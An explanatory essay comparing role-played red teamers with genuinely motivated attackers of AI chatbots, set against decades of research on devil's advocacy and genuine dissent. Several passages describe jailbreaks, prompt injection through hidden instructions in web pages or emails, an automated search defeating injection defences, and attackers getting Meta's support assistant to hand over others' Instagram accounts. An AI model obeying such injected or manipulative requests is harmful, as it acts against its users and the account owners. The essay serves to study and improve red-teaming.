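# Do role-played adversaries probe AI systems as well as genuinely motivated attackers?

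## What separates a role-played adversary from a real attacker?

In red teaming, people attack a plan, an organisation or a computer system on its owner's behalf, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find before an enemy uses them. The attackers, called the red team, may be employees or outsiders. They play a role, trying to do what a spy or thief would do without sharing that person's motives. Companies that build AI chatbots now use red teams to look for dangerous behaviour, usually before a release. How much these companies learn depends partly on whether red teams find what real attackers find.

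People appointed opponents long before computing. In the Catholic Church, an official known as the devil's advocate argued against candidates for sainthood. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, dates the office to 1587 and says the official had to write out every possible argument against the candidate, even slight ones. Fanning, in *Promotor Fidei*, adds that the official had to suggest natural explanations for miracles and selfish motives for heroic deeds. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to the Prussian army's tabletop wargame of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set red teams on classified computer systems, and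 the wider security industry took up the method. AI companies adopted it late. Michigan Public (2023) reported that more than 2,000 people spent three days attacking eight chatbots at the hacker conference Def Con in August 2023.

Researchers who study group decisions took the term "devil's advocate" from the Church. In devil's advocacy, an appointed person criticises a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a second plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates the two. In genuine dissent, the person who disagrees actually holds the opposing view.

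*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that what counts as red teaming in AI is still unclear. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 published exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and the other 190 used automated attacks, mostly with other AI models. Organisers usually begin their instructions to an attacking model by giving it a role and a goal, so these models are literally role-playing.

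### Attacks on a language model

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to reply to the text it receives. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. Attacking a model takes no programming. At Def Con, a student obtained a credit card number from a chatbot by disguising the number as the answer to a harmless question.

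A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or filtered it not to produce, often by wrapping the forbidden request in fiction. Most jailbreaks work only on some requests, but a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the jailbreaker, a user working against the developer, from the prompt injector, an outsider working against the user, for instance to steal files.

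The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which some attempt works. An attacker who breaks every scenario, but needs fifty tries for each, has a success rate of 2% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. It also matters whether the attacks are adaptive (the attacker changes them in response to the defence) or static (the tester replays a fixed list of old ones).

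### Four kinds of adversary

An assigned adversary is a person or model told to attack a system or oppose a plan, regardless of what they want or believe. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teams in companies and universities, described the job as simulating hostile hackers.

A paid-by-result attacker is paid only when an attack succeeds, either in a prize competition or through a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company, tricked AI customer service agents into revealing secrets and taking unauthorised actions. The work brought in more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends.

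A self-motivated attacker attacks without being asked, out of curiosity, enjoyment, conviction or a desire for status, and means no harm. The jailbreakers whom Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* are examples. A malicious attacker wants the harm that the attack makes possible.

An assigned tester stops when the time runs out and the report is in. A bounty hunter stops when the owner accepts the flaw and pays. A hobbyist may stop once the model gives way, but a malicious attacker still has to use that to get money, an account or a weapon. These categories describe people's situations more than their characters, so a salaried tester can be fascinated by the work, and a hobbyist can also collect a bounty.

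### A tester and a fraudster at the same chatbot

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of their Instagram accounts get back in. Attackers used it to hijack 20,225 accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. They could do this without a clever jailbreak. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker simply asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. Some hijackers were after short account names, which they said could be resold for more than half a million dollars. Others wanted an audience, and put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account. Meta said the assistant had worked as intended, but a separate piece of code had failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account's owner.

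When Meta launched this assistant, the company promised to test it for bias and for consistent, accurate answers. A tester given that brief would spend the allotted days trying to make the chatbot say something false or offensive, and would earn the same salary whether the findings were grave or trivial. The fraudster wants the account and doesn't care what the chatbot says. A plain request is enough if it works, whether the fault lies in the model or in the code behind it. A tester who stumbled on the same route would report it, while the fraudster would use it to take another account.

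This case can't establish that the hijackers found the flaw because they wanted the accounts. A tester told to take over an account by any available means might well find it within a day, while a convicted fraudster restricted to grading the chatbot's answers would probably miss it. The tester and the hijackers differ in motive, but also in what they are looking for and what they may touch, and either of those differences could explain why the hijackers found the flaw.

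### What travels with motive

This problem affects nearly every comparison between hired and real attackers. At least seven things tend to accompany a real motive, and an observer can mistake any of them for an effect of the motive.

- Number of people. A red team is small, and a public chatbot meets everyone who cares to try. If each attacker independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, ten attackers find it about 10% of the time and five hundred find it more than 99% of the time. (Real attackers copy one another, so the true gain is smaller.)
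- Time. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. A malicious attacker has no closing date.
- Skill. Organisers have recruited everyone from crowdworkers with no stated qualification to licensed professionals and security specialists.
- Knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internal workings, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final text.
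- Feedback. An attacker who gets a score after every attempt can improve by small steps, while one who sees only refusals has to guess. The Instagram hijackers had unmistakable feedback, since the account either opened or it didn't.
- Freedom from rules. Organisers frequently tell human testers what not to do. One practitioner in *Organization Matters* received a list of keywords, and the team's discussions stayed within it.
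- What counts as success. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes the type of attacker, the vulnerability sought and the criteria for success among the questions an organiser should settle in advance. Real attackers settle them for themselves.

These factors can make a large difference even when the attacker is a program with no motive. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, one that marks the text the model should trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of test scenarios. The researchers then ran an automated search that proposed attacks, kept the promising ones and varied them. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence on the same benchmark. The search differed from the static attacks in its ability to adapt and the computing effort behind it.

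The wording of instructions also matters, though less. Feffer and colleagues kept one AI attacker fixed and varied only its instructions, across 45 versions and 20,812 usable attempts. The attacker succeeded in 21.7% of attempts when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Changing the kind of harm under test shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). The figures for examples and definitions call for some caution because both features were built into five instruction templates, and other differences between the templates may explain part of the gap. People may also respond to wording differently than this model did. Still, if changing the instructions can affect an attacker's results this much, a gap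 between two groups given different instructions is weak evidence about what either group wanted.

Not all seven favour the real attacker. A developer can show its own testers the model's internals and the filters' design, and can promise that nobody will ban or prosecute them. A criminal attacking a commercial chatbot usually has none of these advantages. So a red team might match real attackers only because its better access makes up for weaker motivation, or fall short only because it had ten days. A clean test of motive would hold all seven fixed and vary only what the attacker wants.

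### Three meanings of "as effective"

Even a clean test would need a definition of doing well, and there are at least three in use.

One standard for probing well is finding as many serious flaws as possible. Nasr and colleagues come close to this standard when they argue that a defence should face the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. They borrow this reasoning from computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if the best-equipped attackers cannot reliably get past it.

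Probing well can also mean finding the flaws that real attackers will use, which may be few and simple. Majumdar and colleagues want more red teaming of this sort because real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers. The Instagram case fits their description. A technically skilled team could have found many sophisticated ways to confuse Meta's assistant without ever asking it for someone else's account. By this definition, malicious attackers cannot do worse than role-played ones, because the flaws they use set the standard. The only open question is how many of those flaws the role-played adversary finds first.

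The third is getting the owner to act. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a performance unless somebody tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes. Owners have an incentive to let that happen, because an exercise can reassure the public and investors without changing the product. An assigned adversary does have the advantage of official standing. The devil's advocate had an extreme form of it. Burtsell notes that no important step towards sainthood was valid unless that official was present. Few red teams can block a release in this way, but they at least report to someone who can.

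Malicious attackers have no reason to tell a system's owner about the flaws they find. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the Instagram method was circulating on Telegram from late March, and Meta left the route open for about two months. Meta disabled the tool within a day or two after the hijackers publicly took over well-known accounts. The attack did nothing to inform Meta during those two months, but once it was public, it brought a faster response than most reports do.

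An adversary can therefore probe well in one sense and badly in another, largely because of when it stops searching. A thief with a reliable way in has little reason to look for a second, so thieves may be poor at producing a full list of flaws but a good guide to the ones that matter to thieves. A tester whose employer counts findings has reason to keep looking and may report two hundred flaws, most of which no criminal would bother with. Bounty hunters look where the owner has agreed to pay, so how well their findings reflect the serious flaws depends on how the owner wrote the rules.

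The attack success rate doesn't measure how many separate flaws the attackers found, whether a criminal would use them, or whether anyone repaired them afterwards. A rate of 90% can come from one flaw that works nearly every time or from dozens of different ones.

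## Does an appointed critic improve decisions at all?

An assigned adversary could be much less effective than a real one and still be worth having if it is better than none. Management researchers have tested this since the late 1960s, using business plans rather than computer systems. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counts 52 studies of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and related procedures in the fifty years after the first study.

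### Mason at RMK Abrasives

In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) wanted a planning technique that would both expose the assumptions underlying a plan, so that managers could reconsider them, and suggest more relevant ones. Existing techniques often failed to do this, so Mason tried a new one at the company RMK Abrasives.

*An empirical investigation of dialectical inquiry in group problem-solving technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how the company's top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how to run it. They had to decide before anyone could test who was right. The executives had believed they were arguing about the figures, but Mason took ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that every item could support either side's plan. He presented both cases to them, focusing on the assumptions and adding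 no new data, and then asked them to write a new plan.

In *Assumptional Analysis* (1979), Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann turned this into a systematic procedure for uncovering and challenging assumptions. In a closely related version that Simko describes, planners list the assumptions behind a strategy, negate each one, and check whether the existing data would support a different strategy built on the negations. They then rate the assumptions for importance and certainty, and build a final plan on the ones they can accept.

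### One plan, two procedures

Suppose a furniture maker sells sofas for $1,000 through independent shops, which keep $300 of each sale. The sales director proposes to drop the shops and sell only online. Home delivery would cost $120 a sofa, and each return would cost $600. The director assumes that 5% of sofas will be returned, so returns would cost an average of $30 per sofa sold and the company would gain $150 per sofa.

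In devil's advocacy, as the Open University's *Difference and challenge in teams* describes it, the director presents the plan and a colleague searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies. This critic might discover that the 5% comes from the company's online sales of lamps, which, unlike sofas, customers don't need to try before buying. If 30% of sofas came back, returns would cost $180 per sofa sold, wiping out the whole gain. The critic puts this in a report or argues it face to face while senior managers watch. The managers can then accept the plan, change it or send it back.

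Dialectical inquiry uses one group to develop the plan, another to develop a counterplan, and a third, which includes the senior manager, to review them. The director's group gives the counterplan group a list of its key assumptions. The counterplan group looks for a plausible opposite to each assumption and reinterprets the data accordingly. Suppose 60% of sofa buyers visit the website before they buy. The director takes this to mean that customers are ready to order online, but the counterplan group points out that these people saw the website and went to a shop anyway. Its counterplan keeps the shops and pays for better displays.

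The two groups present their plans to the review group and probe each other's plans for weaknesses until the arguments start to repeat and a facilitator stops the debate. Everyone then works together to discard weak assumptions, reword others so both sides can accept them, and devise simple tests for the rest, such as selling sofas online for three months in a town with no shop. They may end up with a plan neither group proposed, perhaps a few small showrooms where customers try a sofa and order it online.

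This approach requires a second team and a second plan, but it gives managers an alternative, whereas devil's advocacy may leave them with a discredited plan and no replacement. Red teams mostly work like the devil's advocate, since they report flaws and leave the owner to fix them.

### Opposition on paper

Laboratory researchers often compared these procedures with what Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, calls the expert approach. In this approach, decision makers get a staff expert's analysis and proposal, with no opposition.

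Simko describes several early experiments by Richard Cosier and colleagues. In one, from 1978, 108 business undergraduates ran a small imaginary shop that sold two products, and made eight rounds of decisions about things like price and advertising. After the second round, some students received a plan alone, some a plan with a counterplan, some a plan with a critique, and some no advice. The students with the critique earned more than those with the counterplan or the plan alone in all three simulated markets. They earned more than the students with no advice in two of the three.

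In a companion experiment, 84 MBA students made predictions using advice that either conflicted or largely agreed. They rated the conflicting advice as more helpful, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. A client's satisfaction with a critic is therefore poor evidence that the critic helped.

Dialectical inquiry did badly in some of this work. Cosier and Aplin (1980) posted a case and a committee report to planners at United Way of America, a charity. Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to the plans of people who had received a plan and counterplan. But in *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980), Cosier found no significant overall difference between the two methods, although the decision context seemed to affect how well dialectical inquiry worked.

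Critics of these experiments objected that Cosier and colleagues had left out the debate, which Mason had treated as essential. Participants in the dialectical condition read two rival plans with no attack on either, while those in the devil's advocacy condition read an attack on the plan. An experiment that Schwenk ran in 1982 gives this objection some support. Undergraduates who received a critique, with or without a counterplan, did better than those who received only a counterplan. The counterplan may therefore have done poorly in the earlier experiments because no criticism came with it.

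The two sides also disagreed about what kind of problem to use. Cosier and Schwenk (1980) asked 96 undergraduates to predict a company's price/earnings ratio (its share price divided by its earnings per share) from three financial measures. That question has a right answer, but Mason had designed dialectical inquiry for cases where managers disagree about what the problem is. In 1981 Cosier defended laboratory work by asking where medicine would be if it dismissed all research without real subjects in real settings. The next year Mitroff, Mason's collaborator, wrote that the method depends on heated debate among people with a stake in the outcome, "not naive subjects".

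Cosier had a point, because the field researchers made no comparison with other methods, so nobody can tell whether the executives at RMK Abrasives would have written an equally good plan without Mason. Fjermestad found that case and field studies still support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The results also depend on whether participants take part in the conflict or passively receive it.

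The passive experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about red teams, because the researchers wrote the critique in advance. The experiments could test whether decision makers benefit from reading criticism, but not whether an appointed critic would have thought of that criticism.

### Groups that did their own arguing

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) used a setup closer to a real meeting. According to Simko, they had groups of MBA students work on a business case by dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which members look for a decision they can all support. Management educators and researchers then judged each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups did better than the consensus groups on both measures, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. But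 members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to go on working together, which matters to a company that needs the same people to carry out the plan.

A group can also look good just because it contains one good planner. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, therefore compared groups with their own members. Groups that used either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone. According to Simko, they also did better than their best member. Consensus groups showed no significant gain on either comparison. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for appointed critics, because it suggests that arguing led the groups to something no member had come up with alone.

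MBA students may not argue the way experienced managers do. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) made the same three-way comparison with fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning, and followed them over time. Fjermestad cites Schweiger and colleagues' 1986 and 1989 work as evidence that organised conflict improves the results of face-to-face teams.

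The critic's value may also depend on who has to use the criticism. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. They put people of similarly high or low cognitive complexity (roughly, how many distinctions a person draws when thinking about a problem) in the same group, and assigned each group to either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than dialectical groups, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to write their plans. Devil's advocacy groups with low-complexity members produced worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members participated less equally. Each of the four combinations had only about six groups, so these differences need to be replicated. Every group also used some form of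 opposition, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the weakest groups would have done better without a critic.

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared both methods with the expert approach in groups that met in person or worked through computers. Devil's advocacy groups considered more alternative solutions to a case problem and chose a better recommendation than either the dialectical or the expert groups. This is a little surprising, since a devil's advocate offers no alternative. Perhaps a counterplan narrows the discussion to two options, while criticism alone leads people to look for others. The groups on computers also considered more alternatives than those meeting in person, though they took more rounds of voting to agree.

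The benefit of conflict doesn't always carry over to online discussion. Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, found no difference in decision effectiveness between dialectical and consensus groups that met only online.

Much of this evidence rests on judges' opinions of written recommendations that nobody carried out. Simko instead used a computerised business game in which groups ran competing firms and faced the results of their decisions over several simulated periods. Dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus in experiments with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. In an earlier business-game paper, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), Simko reported that dialectical inquiry gave firms a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants who used dialectical inquiry were also the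 most satisfied, contrary to the earlier finding that people prefer consensus.

### Adding up the experiments

Schwenk published two meta-analyses of this literature. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by converting the difference each one found to a common scale rather than just counting how many studies favored each method. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, used the technique to settle a dispute about which method works better, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. If changing how the results are combined can change the conclusion, the individual experiments can't have strongly favored one method.

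There is stronger evidence that an appointed critic improves decisions compared with having no critic. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 review found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk likewise say earlier research showed that both conflict methods improve on the expert approach.

Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that organised criticism works better than unopposed advice, but they don't establish whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better in general. Devil's advocacy tends to outperform dialectical inquiry when researchers give participants the opposing material, and it also did so in Valacich and Schwenk's groups, but the reverse was true in Simko's business games. A company choosing between them would do better to consider whether it lacks criticism of its plan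 or an alternative plan.

### The opponent nobody invited

Some of the gain may have little to do with opposition. A person who reads a plan and a critique has more to think about than a person who reads only the plan, and a group that holds a structured argument may work harder. Extra reading can't explain the whole gain, because students in the 1978 shop experiment who received a counterplan also had extra material and still earned less than those who received a critique. But a fair test would give the unopposed group as much additional information and time.

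The field evidence also doesn't show that role-play works, because Mason's executives really did disagree. Mason organised their dispute and spoke for both sides, but didn't have to invent a view that nobody held. The success of dialectical inquiry in companies may therefore come partly from genuine dissent, which is missing when a laboratory researcher hands a student a counterplan. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, separated genuine dissent from role-play by varying both whether group members really disagreed and whether one of them played devil's advocate.

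The experiments on the two procedures compared appointed critics with each other and with unopposed experts, consensus groups and people without advice, but never with an opponent who would profit if the plan failed. Even a sincere dissenter in a planning meeting usually wants the company to do well. A rival furniture maker, by contrast, might see that the abandoned shops would have empty floor space and offer to fill it with its own sofas. A devil's advocate might think of that too, but these experiments give no estimate of how often.

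## Does genuine dissent work better than assigned dissent?

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before testing them. Nemeth's research on juries and business groups suggested that people think more widely when someone disagrees with them, even if that person is wrong. Organisations want this without the bad feeling, so they appoint someone to disagree. Nemeth wanted to know whether listeners respond to an appointed dissenter as they do to a sincere one.

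### The same words, sincere or assigned

Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments on this in 2001, and Nemeth retells both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case through computers. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that rose in $75,000 steps to a top band of over $525,000. Pretests had shown that this case drew low awards, and every participant started below $150,000.

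Participants thought they were reading one another's arguments, but the researchers had written them all beforehand. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low award. In one condition the remaining member, person B, agreed too. In the other two conditions, B argued for a high award, using identical arguments in both. Participants in one of these conditions understood this to be B's real opinion, while those in the other knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

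Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides about equally. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. They seemed to be bolstering their first opinion, although a devil's advocate is meant to make people question it.

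This result is compatible with Schwenk's finding that people make better judgments with a devil's advocate than without one. Nemeth compared people who faced a devil's advocate with people who faced a sincere dissenter, so the advocate could have been less effective than the dissenter and still better than no dissent at all.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates fail only because nobody knows what they really think. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, an accomplice of the researchers, typed objections from a script. In one condition, the accomplice disagreed with the others without being asked to play a role. In three more, the experimenter asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate. The other members either didn't know the advocate's real view, knew that the advocate privately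 agreed with them, or knew that the advocate believed the objections. Everyone then listed as many solutions as they could.

Almost everyone had expected the advocate's real view to matter, but it made no difference on any measure. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they had faced the sincere dissenter. Most surprisingly, even the advocate who believed the objections did not produce this benefit. That advocate held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and typed the same words, and the others knew it. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked for the objections.

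Nemeth suggests that role-playing doesn't take the courage that real dissent does, and that people engage differently with someone whose mind they can't change. She makes the same point about pretence in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. This explanation is plausible, but others fit too. For example, listeners may have taken the experimenter's request as a sign that the objections were a formality.

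### The sincere dissenter was acting too

Nemeth and colleagues compared a dissenter whom listeners believed to be sincere with one they knew to be playing a part. In the first experiment, person B's arguments were preprogrammed whether B was supposed to be sincere or not. In the second, the accomplice typed from a script in every condition, including the one with "authentic" dissent. That accomplice was more or less an assigned adversary who kept the assignment secret, so such an adversary would presumably have done as well as a real one.

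The whole effect therefore came from the listeners. As in the earlier experiments with prewritten critiques, the results can't show whether genuine or assigned dissenters would think of better objections.

Nemeth's retelling also ranks the results without giving their size, so it's hard to say how much a company would lose by appointing critics instead of relying on genuine ones. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) adds two reservations about such research. A person who reads an opposing view on a screen may react differently from one who has to argue with a colleague, and more creative solutions aren't necessarily better.

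Several later experiments used live groups whose members really did disagree. They are evidence on whether genuine dissent generally works better than assigned dissent, but they don't replicate Nemeth's scripted design. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, a paper on student groups, describes the research to date as favouring natural over contrived dissent, though it still lists devil's advocacy among the ways to create disagreement.

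### What groups look up

Groups that lean towards a decision tend to look for information that supports it, a confirmation bias that can do damage before anyone starts to argue. In the earlier example of the furniture maker, managers who liked the plan to sell only online might ask for reports on successful online shops and never ask what returns cost.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested both kinds of dissent against this bias. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. The researchers had some groups of each type use devil's advocacy but not others, which gave four combinations with an average of about 17 groups in each.

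Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for evidence. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation. A group whose members disagree has reason to be less confident, and a less confident group is more willing to look at evidence against the option it prefers. An appointed critic may not lower confidence in the same way, because everyone knows that nobody in the group has real doubts.

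In a chapter on their research with groups of two to seven people, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy reduced confirmation bias, though less than genuine dissent did. They also found that the bias was stronger in groups whose members all preferred the same option, and commitment and confidence increased it further.

Unlike Nemeth's participants, the dissenters in these groups held their opinions before the discussion began and chose their own arguments. That makes the experiment more realistic but harder to interpret. Someone who really prefers another option may have noticed different facts or weighed them differently, so some of the advantage of genuine dissent may come from what the dissenter knows rather than from sincerity.

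### When a project is losing money

Greitemeyer and colleagues used a similar design to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Each participant first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used the answers to form groups of three, which then made several decisions in a row.

Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. In the information-search experiment, by contrast, real disagreement accounted for most of the effect. Perhaps a minority member who doubts a losing project is reluctant to keep objecting, and the devil's advocate procedure makes it acceptable to do so. Or perhaps people take a devil's advocate more seriously when at least one other person has doubts. Either way, an organisation may get more from an appointed critic when some of its members already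 disagree.

### Facts that no one person has

A group can also fail because each member knows something the others don't. In a hidden profile, the facts that all members share point to a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling what each alone knows. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave a task of this kind to 447 students in groups of three, and could analyse 135 of the groups.

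The students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each described by ten facts. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good points and six bad ones. In a pretest, 62 of the 71 students who saw all the facts (87%) chose the best candidate. But each member of an experimental group saw only six facts about each candidate. For each weaker candidate, these were all four good points and only two of the bad ones, so the weaker candidates looked better. In another pretest, only nine of the 83 students who saw a partial set like this (11%) chose the best candidate.

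After the students named their favourites, the researchers formed groups with different mixtures of opinion. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had some unique information.

- When all three members favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) found the right one.
- When members disagreed but nobody favoured the right candidate, 12 of 46 groups (26%) found it.
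- When members disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) found it.
- All 19 comparison groups whose members had the full information chose correctly.

Everyone in the groups behind the 26% figure started out wrong, but disagreement still helped, apparently because it kept people talking. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups without it, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. Members of one unanimous group exchanged no facts. They shared their preferences, found that they matched, and chose that candidate.

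The gap between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, though (p = 0.044), and it would not have if one more unanimous group had found the right pilot. The gap between 26% and 62% is much stronger evidence that it helps to have someone in the group who is right. Most groups with such a member reached the right answer, even though that person had seen too little of the information to prove the case alone and was outnumbered or faced two other opinions.

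Other results on disagreement are mixed. In the original hidden-profile experiment, run by Stasser and Titus in 1985 and described by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups designed to disagree found the answer 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. This may be because the experiment was a weak test of disagreement. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, but this produced the intended pattern of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups.

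*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) tested both dissent and training. Some groups first did an exercise that taught them about either the bias towards facts everyone already knows or the bias towards members' first preferences. The training led groups to discuss more information but didn't improve their decisions. Dissent improved decisions, but only in groups without training. It also seemed to work differently than in the pilot-selection groups. Members who disagreed exchanged information more one-sidedly but individually judged it more fairly. The quality of a group's decision was related to these individual judgments, not to the discussion.

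Neither hidden-profile experiment included a devil's advocate. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested one in *Uncovering hidden profiles* and found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, so assigned dissent can help people bring out scattered information. The devil's advocacy groups also had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought could make a decision harder to carry out. They warned that the benefit of devil's advocacy might shrink if the right answer were better hidden. Because they compared the advocate with free discussion, their result doesn't show whether genuine dissenters would have done better.

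In experiments that compare the two directly, genuine dissent has fairly consistently worked better than assigned dissent. There is much less evidence that assigned dissent is useless or makes things worse.

### A model can't tell who means it

If a salaried tester and a fraudster type exactly the same request into the same chatbot, it receives the same text from both and, apart from randomness in how it generates text, gives both the same reply. Nemeth's participants reacted differently to identical arguments because they knew who was sincere, but the chatbot has no comparable information.

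The model may have indirect clues about a user's motive. A user can claim to be a safety researcher, and a developer can treat a new account differently from an established one. But a fraudster can type the same claim as easily as a tester. If testers write in a way that makes their requests look like tests, the model may respond to that too, but the cause is then the wording, which testers can change without changing what they want.

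Sincerity can still affect an attack by changing what the attacker tries or how long they keep trying. Neither effect could occur in Nemeth's experiment, because every dissenter followed the same script. The 2001 results therefore give no reason to think an assigned adversary's prompts will work less well than a criminal's.

### The people who read the report

A red team's audience most resembles the listeners in Nemeth's experiments. A red team reports to developers who have usually spent months on a product and think it is nearly ready. A tester might tell them that their email assistant forwarded a private invoice in 3 of 50 attempts, after reading a message with hidden instructions. If the developers behave like Nemeth's participants, they may spend the meeting thinking of reasons their first opinion was right. They could say that few customers will receive such a message, that fifty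 attempts is a lot, and that the tester's job is to find something wrong.

However, a tester can run the attack again while the developers watch. Nemeth's dissenters couldn't do anything similar, because no one can demonstrate the right compensation for pain and suffering. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues discuss earlier research on tasks where a member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. In those tasks, one correct member tends to be enough for the group to reach it.

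So the tester's status should matter little to whether developers accept that the flaw exists. It may matter more when they decide how serious the flaw is, how likely someone is to exploit it, and whether to delay a release, because these are matters of judgment. It could also affect how they fix the flaw. Participants in Nemeth's second experiment listed solutions to a problem, roughly as engineers do after they accept a finding. An assigned critic didn't help them think of more solutions.

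Nemeth's result for assigned advocates who believed what they argued is troubling for a company that hires people sincerely worried about its products and makes them its official red team, because colleagues may treat a serious warning as part of the job. But Nemeth's participants communicated only by computer during a short exercise, while developers may work with the same testers for years and learn to distinguish a routine complaint from real alarm.

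An outsider's sincerity doesn't guarantee influence either. According to Spirituality & Health, the Catholic Church abolished the role of devil's advocate in 1983 and later invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to argue against sainthood for Mother Teresa. Hitchens already opposed her and had called her a fraud. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth guesses that the criticism led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

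Greitemeyer and colleagues' result also suggests that a red team may have the most influence where some of the developers already have doubts. A company that has announced a launch date and spent heavily on a model is in much the same position as the investors in their study. If nobody inside the company wants to reconsider, an official critic may change little.

These are extrapolations from groups of students, employees and managers to AI developers, but they would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could give developers identical reports of a flaw, tell half of them that an assigned tester found it and the other half that an outsider reported it unasked, and count how many in each half recommend a repair. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, says there is some evidence that red teams are valuable in areas such as mock trials and war games, but little general evidence that they improve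 group decisions. Nemeth regards red teaming as a more competitive version of devil's advocacy that still tends to lack authenticity. That criticism concerns a red team's effect on other people's thinking, but a company can benefit without that effect if it repairs the flaws the team finds.

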